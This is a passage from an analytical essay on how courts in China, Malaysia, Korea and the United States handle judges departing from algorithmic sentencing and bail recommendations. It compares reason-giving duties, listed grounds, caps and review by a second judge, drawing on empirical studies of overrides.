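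A federal judge in the United States must also give reasons for departing from a recommended range, but does so in open court, where the defendant can hear them and an appeal court can review them. In the system Luo describes, the judge explains the deviation privately, before the ruling, to people who manage the court. A judge with a sound but unpopular reason has much more to lose by giving it to them than by giving it in open court. If the judge abandons the departure after an alert, the defendant may never learn that the judge favoured a different result.

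Luo also reports that judges start from the outcome the system recommends and then look for precedents to justify it. Written reasons would conceal this anchoring, because the judgment would cite genuine precedents. Judges in one court in Jiangsu province said that a system for drafting whole judgments offered "multiple-choice justice".

Luo gives no figures for how often the alerts appear or how often court leaders refuse a deviation. Some alerts presumably catch real mistakes, such as a sentence above the legal maximum or one that overlooks a relevant ruling. Ryberg describes a proposal by Chiao that leaves judges free to depart, and an alert that only told the judge how colleagues had decided similar cases would resemble it. The main objection is to requiring court leaders to approve a deviation after the alert.

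Chinese prosecutors recommend sentences to the court, sometimes with the help of AI. In data from Shanghai, judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of the others. This gap doesn't show that judges deferred to the software. Prosecutors may have used it mainly in routine cases, where judges would have agreed anyway. A tool that learned from past sentences should also produce recommendations closer to what judges already wanted. Randomly choosing which recommendations got AI support would separate these explanations.

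### Malaysia's advice without rules

Malaysia has used its sentence recommender since February 2020 without any law on how judges should treat it. Officials have repeatedly said that it isn't binding. In December 2025 the country's chief justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, said that judges and magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak are "not bound by the suggestions made by the AI" (Malay Mail, 2025). The AI Atlas found no AI-specific rules for criminal proceedings as of July 2026, although judges' codes of ethics require them to exercise independent judgement.

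The closest thing to official guidance about departures comes from an interview with Abang Iskandar, then the senior judge for the two states. In *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, he told Liew that no two cases are identical, so judges may reject a recommendation if the system's inputs leave out something unique to the case. This is Meehl's broken leg as a ground for departure. The interview lists employment, age, marital status, nationality, sex and "past acquittals" among those inputs. "Acquittals" may be a slip for convictions, which the AI Atlas lists. If the system does use acquittals, judges would have a strong reason to distrust it, since an acquittal shouldn't add to a later sentence.

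The first two cases show how little that guidance settled. Ker (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time*, describes how Jessica Ombou Kakayun, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, sentenced two men on the same day after both pleaded guilty to drug possession. Christopher Divineson Moinol had 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. She gave him the nine months the system recommended. Denis Modili, the man mentioned earlier, had 0.01 grams, and she gave him twelve months when the system recommended ten.

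Modili had a sixteenth as much of the drugs as the other man but received both the longer recommendation and the longer sentence. The difference may be justified, since he was already serving another sentence and may have had a worse record. But neither the magistrate nor the defendant can tell from a bare recommendation of ten months whether it had a sound basis or reflected something odd the system had learned from the 2014–2019 cases.

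Kakayun said she added two months to send a clear message to offenders and would-be offenders in general. Deterrence is a lawful aim, but it has nothing to do with what made Modili's case unusual. It applies equally to Moinol, whose sentence she left at the recommended figure. A principled departure should rest on a reason the judge would act on wherever it holds. Kakayun's reason seems to fail that test, unless Modili's existing sentence or record made the difference.

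Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, had objected that any use of the system violated the constitutional rights to liberty and equal treatment. The magistrate used it anyway and left the legal question to the High Court. The High Court then reduced the sentence without explanation, so judges in later cases could not tell whether deterrence was a bad reason for exceeding the recommendation, whether twelve months was too long, or whether the magistrate should have given the recommendation more weight.

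In 2025 a man with 0.07 grams of methamphetamine appealed against a ten-month sentence that matched the system's recommendation, arguing that the recommendation was excessive. The AI Atlas records that the High Court at Sandakan upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. The court judged the magistrate's reasoning and didn't treat agreement with the system as proof that the sentence was right. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a defendant with little to challenge if the magistrate recites the usual principles and then adopts the system's recommendation.

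The recommendation can also affect the plea. The chief judge in 2020, David Wong, praised the process because the court had told the accused the likely sentence and let him decide whether to maintain his guilty plea. Disclosing the figure makes upward departures harder to defend, because a defendant who keeps his plea expecting ten months has a fair complaint if he gets twelve. A court that discloses it should also warn that the sentence may be higher, or let him reconsider his plea.

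The Khazanah Research Institute found that judges followed the recommendation in only a third of cases, which suggests that many felt free to depart. Ismail worried that young magistrates might accept the tool's answer without question. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he said in Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). The average could hide this problem if experienced judges departed often and new magistrates hardly ever did. When courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the tool in 2021, the Bar Council complained that it had received no guidelines.

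### Korea before deployment

South Korea has a chance to settle these questions in advance. In December 2025 its supreme court adopted a staged plan for AI in the courts that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) argue that designers should build in judicial independence, the duty to give reasons and the principle that punishment must match culpability, instead of adding safeguards afterwards. They also recommend starting with models simple enough to interpret.

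This will need lawyers and engineers to work together. The article's review of Korean research on predicting judgments found no study co-written by an engineer and a jurist, and no legal scholarship that had evaluated a Korean model.

Korea's printed sentencing guidelines don't bind judges, but the Court Organization Act requires a judge who departs from them to give reasons in the written judgment. That duty would naturally cover departures from a new system's recommendations if the system only calculated the guideline range. If it learned its recommendations from past sentences, Korea would have to decide whether judges must also explain departures from a computed average that no public body approved.

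### Who has to explain

The table compares what each system asks of a judge beyond the ordinary reasons for a sentence.

| Where | To follow the recommendation | To depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, risk score | Give other reasons that independently support the sentence | Nothing more |
| US federal courts, Guidelines range | Explain the exact point chosen, if the range is very wide | Give specific reasons, in court and in writing |
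| European Union, high-risk AI | Be ready to explain the system's role to the person affected | Nothing more |
| China, courts with deviation alerts | Nothing more | Justify the deviation to court leaders before ruling |
| Malaysia, sentence recommender | Nothing more | Nothing more |

A judge who is short of time and unsure about a sentence has a reason to choose the option that needs less explaining. A federal judge can avoid a written justification by staying within the guideline range. In Wisconsin, a judge can leave COMPAS out of the stated reasons even if the score affected the sentence, and an appeal court would then have no record of the score's influence to review.

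Wisconsin and European Union law guard against a danger that the field studies described earlier seldom found. But nearly all of that evidence comes from American courts, where judges could ignore a score with almost no consequences for themselves. It is a poor guide to courts where judges must persuade the people in charge before they can depart from a score.

Making it harder for judges to depart from recommendations can improve decisions only if the recommendations are usually better than the judgements they replace. A court can't know whether a risk tool meets that condition until somebody has tested it on local defendants. When the Wisconsin court ruled in 2016, nobody had completed such a test of COMPAS in the state, so the court had good reason to put the burden on judges who wanted to use the score.

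## Which rules keep good departures and prevent bad ones?

Most rules about departures make it easier or harder for a judge to disagree with a recommendation. This can affect judges' decisions even when the recommendation gives them no new information, as happened after Kentucky changed its bail law.

Kentucky court staff phoned a judge within a day of each defendant's arrival at the jail, and could pass on a risk level of low, moderate or high from a 24-point checklist. In June 2011, a new law left the checklist unchanged but recommended release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14, which meant the low and moderate levels. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants on either side of the cutoff, before and after the law. Near the cutoff, the recommendation raised the number of decisions without money bail by 30% to 40%. This estimate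 accounts for the law also requiring judges to consider the risk level, which they had already been using in about 80% of cases.

The share of decisions without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a checklist to recognize that these people were low risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a release went wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give a model of how such pressure distorts decisions. A judge who wants to do the least harm should jail a defendant if the risk of misconduct is above this threshold:

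cost of a needless detention / (cost of a needless detention + cost of a bad release)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the tool recommends jail, and overruling it would double how much a bad release hurts the judge personally, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. A judge who has learned something reassuring about the defendant and puts the risk at 40% will still jail him. If a recommendation to release halves the harm to the judge from a bad release, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%.

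Blame may not fully explain compliance in Kentucky. The legislature had also told judges how much risk it was willing to accept, and some may have complied because they thought it was entitled to decide. It was asking for a large change in practice. About 90% of cases fell below the cutoff, but only 32% of defendants had been getting bail without a money condition. A cutoff matching existing practice would have been 4 points, not 14.

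According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the median Kentucky judge still overruled the recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants about two-thirds of the time, granting only 37% of them release without money bail. The share of these defendants who were released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its starting point within a couple of years. This is compatible with Albright's larger effect, since many defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway.

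### One recommendation, different courtrooms

The Kentucky recommendation also widened a racial gap. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

Departures can create a racial gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In an invented example, one judge follows the recommendation to release defendants without money bail in 60% of cases and hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants. Another follows it in 30% of cases and hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Together they release 54 of the 100 white defendants and 36 of the 100 Black defendants without money bail. Checking each judge's reasons for bias would miss this gap, which appears only when someone compares the courtrooms.

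Judges may also ignore a tool because it gives them information they weren't looking for. Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in July 2020, after ten years of preparation and more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile. In response to the criticism, its designers hid the score from judges. The sentencing form now shows "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a fuller report on the defendant.

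For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in the state's courts, including 15 judges. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the tool's output, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most. The state's sentencing commission also found that judges were ordering no more reports than before.

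Some judges distrusted the tool, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most wanted more data at sentencing, such as evidence about which sentences reduce reoffending. They had settled habits about ordering reports, and in some counties a report took 60 days or more, which a defendant might spend in jail. Pruss therefore doubts that algorithm aversion, in the usual sense of distrusting the machine, explains much of what happened. No rule about departures would have helped, because a judge who never reads a recommendation can't decide whether to depart from it.

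### Too much trust and too little

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews laboratory and field studies that found both automation bias and algorithm aversion. People with automation bias miss problems the system didn't flag and act on its mistakes even when other evidence contradicts them. Training and explicit instructions to check the system reduce this bias but don't eliminate it. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. In other experiments, people showed algorithm aversion by giving too little weight to accurate advice.

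American judges seem to err more often by rejecting good algorithmic recommendations than by following bad ones, but a court can't assume that its own judges do. A rule that makes all departures harder helps a court whose judges reject good recommendations but harms one whose judges follow bad ones, so a better rule would make bad departures harder than good ones.

### Probation officers who overruled a score

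The best evidence on whether such rules work comes from probation. Probation officers decide how closely to supervise people living in the community, so researchers can see who reoffends regardless of what the officer decided, which avoids the selective labels problem.

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under American federal supervision. A 15-item tool assigned each person one of four risk levels, and officers changed the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always upwards. For people whose level changed, the table shows the share arrested within two years, grouped by the tool's level and then by the officer's. It leaves out 33 people the tool rated high risk, too few for a reliable rate, and 175 whom officers moved down to low risk.

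| Risk level | Arrested, grouped by the tool's level | Arrested, grouped by the officer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | – |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| High | – | 16.9% |

The tool's levels separated these people fairly well. After the officers' changes, people at the moderate and high levels had the same arrest rate. The AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

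Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make a good override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both groupings, but that doesn't answer the objection, because both groupings contain the same people and arrests. Officers sometimes raised a level because a condition such as electronic monitoring made more work for them, so those overrides weren't forecasts. Other officers may have been trying to prevent a rare, very serious crime, which would barely change a count of all arrests.

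Even so, other studies have found similar results. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that looked separately at people whose risk level an assessor had changed, the average AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.593.

### Leaving judges free

A judge with free discretion can use any private information without having to justify it. This allows departures for circumstances that nobody could have foreseen, such as probation for the burglar who was paralysed after his assessment, but it also allows departures based on a hunch. Some Kentucky judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others almost never did. Legislators are unlikely to have intended a defendant's bail to depend so much on the judge.

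Judges with full discretion can also be blamed for their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac note that voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but rarely notice a needless imprisonment. They contrast Kentucky, which elects its judges, with New Jersey, where governors who favoured bail reform appointed them. New Jersey's jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. The state changed other things at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it does show why a court can't treat the absence of a rule as neutral.

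### Asking for reasons

A duty to give reasons should discourage departures that the judge can't explain, and it leaves a record that others can check. Its effect depends on what counts as a reason. In Kentucky, a judge could overrule the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". Voices for Children, an American advocacy group, examined overrides of a tool for deciding whether to detain young people. Of the 1,191 young people detained over about a year, the tool had recommended releasing 578. The recorded reason for 65.8% of these overrides was "other".

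Federal probation had a much stricter rule. An officer who wanted to change a risk level for a reason not on the official list had to write a full justification, and a supervisor had to approve it. The AUC for these discretionary overrides still fell, from 0.67 to 0.63. Officers took the requirement seriously, and some wrote long accounts of a person's problems. But more than half of the reasons they gave concerned things the tool already measured, such as drug problems or criminal history, so they were counting those facts twice.

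A better form would require the judge to state whether the score already includes the fact and, if it does, why the score gives it too little weight. A judge who wants to send the burglar to prison for his two thefts would have to explain why the points for those thefts were not enough. Cohen and colleagues didn't test such a form, but it is meant to prevent the error they found most often.

Requiring judges to explain only departures also adds to the pressure, described in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, to follow the recommendation. A court could reduce this pressure by asking for a sentence or two of explanation in every case. That would take time, and busy judges might soon reuse the same explanation for every defendant.

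### Listing the grounds in advance

A court can instead presume that the recommendation is right and list the grounds on which a judge may depart. The Maryland Department of Juvenile Services takes this approach in its form for deciding whether to detain young people. The form lists grounds such as marginal involvement in the offence, or an offence less serious than the charge suggests. An officer who chooses "other" must explain, and the form records whether a supervisor approved. Separate boxes cover cases where a shelter is full or a parent refuses to take the child, so that a shortage of beds isn't recorded as disagreement with the tool.

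Listing the permitted grounds for departure makes departures more consistent, but a bad ground can repeat the same error across many cases. Federal policy let probation officers raise the level the tool assigned to anyone convicted of a sex offence. Officers moved 93% of the people they overrode on this ground to the highest level, whatever their scores. The AUC for the group fell from 0.66 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, so the overrides removed nearly all of the tool's ability to rank these people by risk. They reduced accuracy more than the officers' discretionary overrides did, even though they left less room for hunches. Federal policy now requires officers to complete a background investigation before setting the level.

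A listed ground for departure works like a small formula added to the tool, so a court should test it on past cases, as it would test the tool, and decide how far the ground should move the result. Some grounds don't need a statistical test. If a burglar's record includes a robbery that another man committed, the court only needs proof of the error. The list also needs an open category for events too rare to anticipate, though judges will use it for hunches too.

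### Capping departures

Developers of risk tools have suggested that staff should override no more than 10% of assessments, and perhaps only 2% or 3%, in the hope that they will save overrides for the clearest cases. The studies that Cohen and colleagues review don't support this. In one Canadian sample, staff changed only 6.5% of risk levels, more often downwards than upwards, and accuracy among those cases still fell. In an Ohio study of young offenders, staff changed 7%, and accuracy did not improve.

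The table compares a cap with a duty to give reasons, using ten invented burglary cases heard in order. The court imprisons burglars only to prevent further crime, and we assume the right decision in each case is known. The judge and the tool agree in four cases, and they are right in all four. She wants to depart from the tool's recommendation in the other six, and would be right to do so in three of them. Each cell shows whether the final decision is right.

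| Case | Why the judge wants to depart | No rule | Written reasons | Cap of two, used as cases arrive | Cap of two, saved for the best cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | He looked sullen | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | He has two earlier thefts, which the score counts | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Someone on probation killed a man last week | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
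| 6 | The robbery on his record was another man's | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 7 | His answers made her uneasy, and she can't say why | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 9 | A car crash has left him unable to walk | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 5, 8, 10 | She agrees with the tool | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| **Right decisions** | | **7 of 10** | **8 of 10** | **5 of 10** | **9 of 10** |

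Following the tool every time would also give seven right decisions. When the judge has to give reasons, she abandons three departures that she would be embarrassed to defend in writing, in cases 2, 4 and 7. The departures in cases 2 and 4 were mistakes, but the one in case 7 was right, so she gets eight cases right. She still counts the thefts twice in case 3. If the form included a question about whether the score already covered them, she would get nine right. If "public safety" counted as a reason, she could depart in all six cases and would be back to seven.

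The cap gives either the best result or the worst, depending on how she uses it. If she departs whenever she feels strongly, she uses up her allowance by case 3 and must imprison a man who can't walk. To do better, she would have to know which cases were coming and which of her reasons were good, and a judge who knew that would hardly need a cap. Caseloads also differ, and a judge who happens to hear three cases with mistaken records needs three departures.

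A cap on the size of departures is less arbitrary. If judges could change a sentence by no more than two months, a judge acting on a weak hunch could do only limited damage, and the earlier calculations suggest that small departures are usually safer than large ones. But the cap would restrict a departure based on a hospital report as much as one based on a vague impression. A court could allow any judge a small departure and require documented evidence for a larger one. Officials may also evade a strict limit. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers forbidden to override a score might alter the answers used to calculate it, and then the records would no longer show the disagreement.

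### A second judge

Review by a second judge can make sentencing more accurate even if most proposed departures are mistakes. Suppose a judge proposes 100 departures, of which 40 are right. Allowing them all would gain 40 correct decisions and lose 60, a net loss of 20. If a second judge approved 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, there would be a net gain of 10.

A second judge's review helps only if that judge can tell good departures from bad ones. Supervisors approved the federal probation overrides, and accuracy still fell. The study doesn't report how many requests they refused, but a supervisor who reads only the officer's justification will probably be persuaded by it, since the officer wrote it to persuade. A second judge should therefore see the file and the recommendation before reading the first judge's reasons. Even then, the two judges may share a mistaken belief,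 such as that an out-of-state address predicts a missed court date.

Review would also delay hearings, so courts might reserve it for departures that add a lot of prison time. A colleague with no power over the judge's career should do the review. Where court leaders must approve a departure, as with the Chinese alerts, judges may give up sound departures to avoid trouble.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

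A judge could record a provisional sentence and a risk estimate before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. This would stop the recommendation from anchoring the judge's first view of the case. It would also give the court a record, which Virginia never had, of what judges thought before the tool could influence them. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice after committing to a preliminary decision.

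In the medical studies discussed earlier, clinicians also answered before seeing the system's advice, and they often stuck to a first answer that was wrong. A judge who has written down 20 months may likewise feel obliged to defend that figure. Keeping the provisional figure confidential, and using it only for research and feedback, might make it easier to abandon.

Courts would also have to change how they deliver the score, which is often included in the probation officer's report. They could send it separately after the judge had entered a provisional decision. This small administrative change would help a court find out whether its other rules were working.

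### Showing the recommendation only where it helps

If recommendations lead judges to give less weight to their own information, a court might withhold them in cases where they add little. McLaughlin and Spiess show in their model that an algorithm can lead to better final decisions if it gives no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. The judge loses some information but doesn't have to justify departing from a recommendation that is little better than chance.

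In a later online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to decide whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew the job each applicant wanted, and the algorithm knew the applicant's personality type. Using either fact alone, one could be right 76% of the time. All the engineers were good hires, so participants needed help only with sales and communications applicants. The researchers therefore designed some of the advice for those two jobs and relied on participants to ignore it for engineers. With the best version of the advice, participants did better than both unaided people and the algorithm alone.

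For one personality type, this meant recommending against hiring even though at least half of those applicants were good, because the good ones were mostly engineers. The advice worked only because participants knew when to overrule it. Such advice would be hard to defend in a criminal court, because a defendant whose judge followed every recommendation would get a worse recommendation than the system could have given, in order to help defendants whose judges sometimes departed from it. The researchers also knew exactly what their participants knew, whereas no designer of a sentencing tool knows exactly what judges know.

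Withholding advice is easier to justify, but judges may infer something from a missing recommendation, as Virginia's judges did from an empty box. One Pennsylvania judge told Pruss that the words "Additional Information" could raise concern about how dangerous a defendant was, although the same words also appear for people at low risk. A court that withholds a recommendation should say so plainly, for example by printing that the tool can't distinguish this person's risk from the average.

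### More latitude for judges with good records

About 10% of the mid-Atlantic bail judges improved on the algorithm, so a court might want to give those judges more freedom, but it would first have to identify them. Each of the 62 judges heard about 610 cases in three and a half years and departed in roughly 110. Suppose someone could grade 100 of a judge's departures and found 55 right. A judge who departed at random, and was right half the time, would do at least that well about 18% of the time. In practice, nobody can grade the departures in which the judge jailed someone the tool would have released, so the sample is even smaller.

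A record of judges' forecasts would also miss much of what they do at sentencing. A judge who spares young offenders because they are less to blame might look like a poor forecaster. If a judge's freedom to depart depended on this record, he could protect that freedom by imprisoning more people, since a needless prison term is never recorded as an error.

Giving some judges more power to depart than others could also threaten judicial independence. Someone would have to choose the measure, grade the judges and reduce a colleague's authority, and that person could use the process to punish unpopular rulings. By contrast, a legislature can require every judge to explain departures without singling anyone out. Unequal power would also be unfair to defendants. If two burglars had the same injury, only the one who came before a judge licensed to depart could receive a shorter sentence because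 of it.

Private feedback avoids most of these problems. A court could tell each judge how often people they released against the tool's advice went on to offend, and how that compares with colleagues' results, while leaving all judges the same powers. Judges might still resist. Pruss describes earlier studies in which police officers and legal professionals who feared that a tool would monitor them responded by stalling or by spoiling its data. Judges might cooperate more if the figures went only to them and to independent researchers.

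### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Green thinks rules like these can distract from a more basic problem, which is that governments use the promise of human oversight to justify tools they shouldn't be using. He examined 41 laws and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these documents assume, and that the documents therefore do harm by reassuring the public and shifting responsibility from the agency that chose the tool to the official who uses it.

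His clearest example of that shift comes from policing. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. A judge who follows a badly calibrated risk score could likewise be blamed for a mistake that began when someone bought the tool.

Green concludes that if a tool needs frequent overrides to be safe, the government should improve it or stop using it. This seems right for inaccurate tools. If a score overstates everyone's risk, the government should recalibrate it rather than rely on each judge to subtract the right amount.

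Green says the same about tools that leave out something essential to the decision, but here his argument goes too far. No risk score measures how much punishment a burglary deserves, and no system can include every injury that might happen after an assessment. Read strictly, his argument would rule out nearly every risk tool at sentencing, including those that predict one thing accurately. He doubts that judges can supply the missing considerations because people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises. This effect, the philosophy anchoring discussed earlier, was small in the bail experiment.

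Green acknowledges that some people also correct a tool's mistakes. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many scores that a software fault had made wrong. Pruss describes another study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, in which workers reduced the gap between Black and white children that the tool's recommendations would have produced. These workers had information of their own and used it, as good departures require. But a court can't assume that its judges will do as well just because they have the power to depart.

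Green would instead require agencies to show in writing, before using a tool, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to seek public approval. A court could show that its oversight works by testing its own rules. It could use random assignment, as Dane County did with its printout, to compare two forms for explaining departures, one where judges give a reason and one where they also state whether the score already includes it. In bail cases, the court could then see which form led judges to release people who stayed out of trouble. In sentencing, it could at least count how often judges gave a reason that was already in the score.
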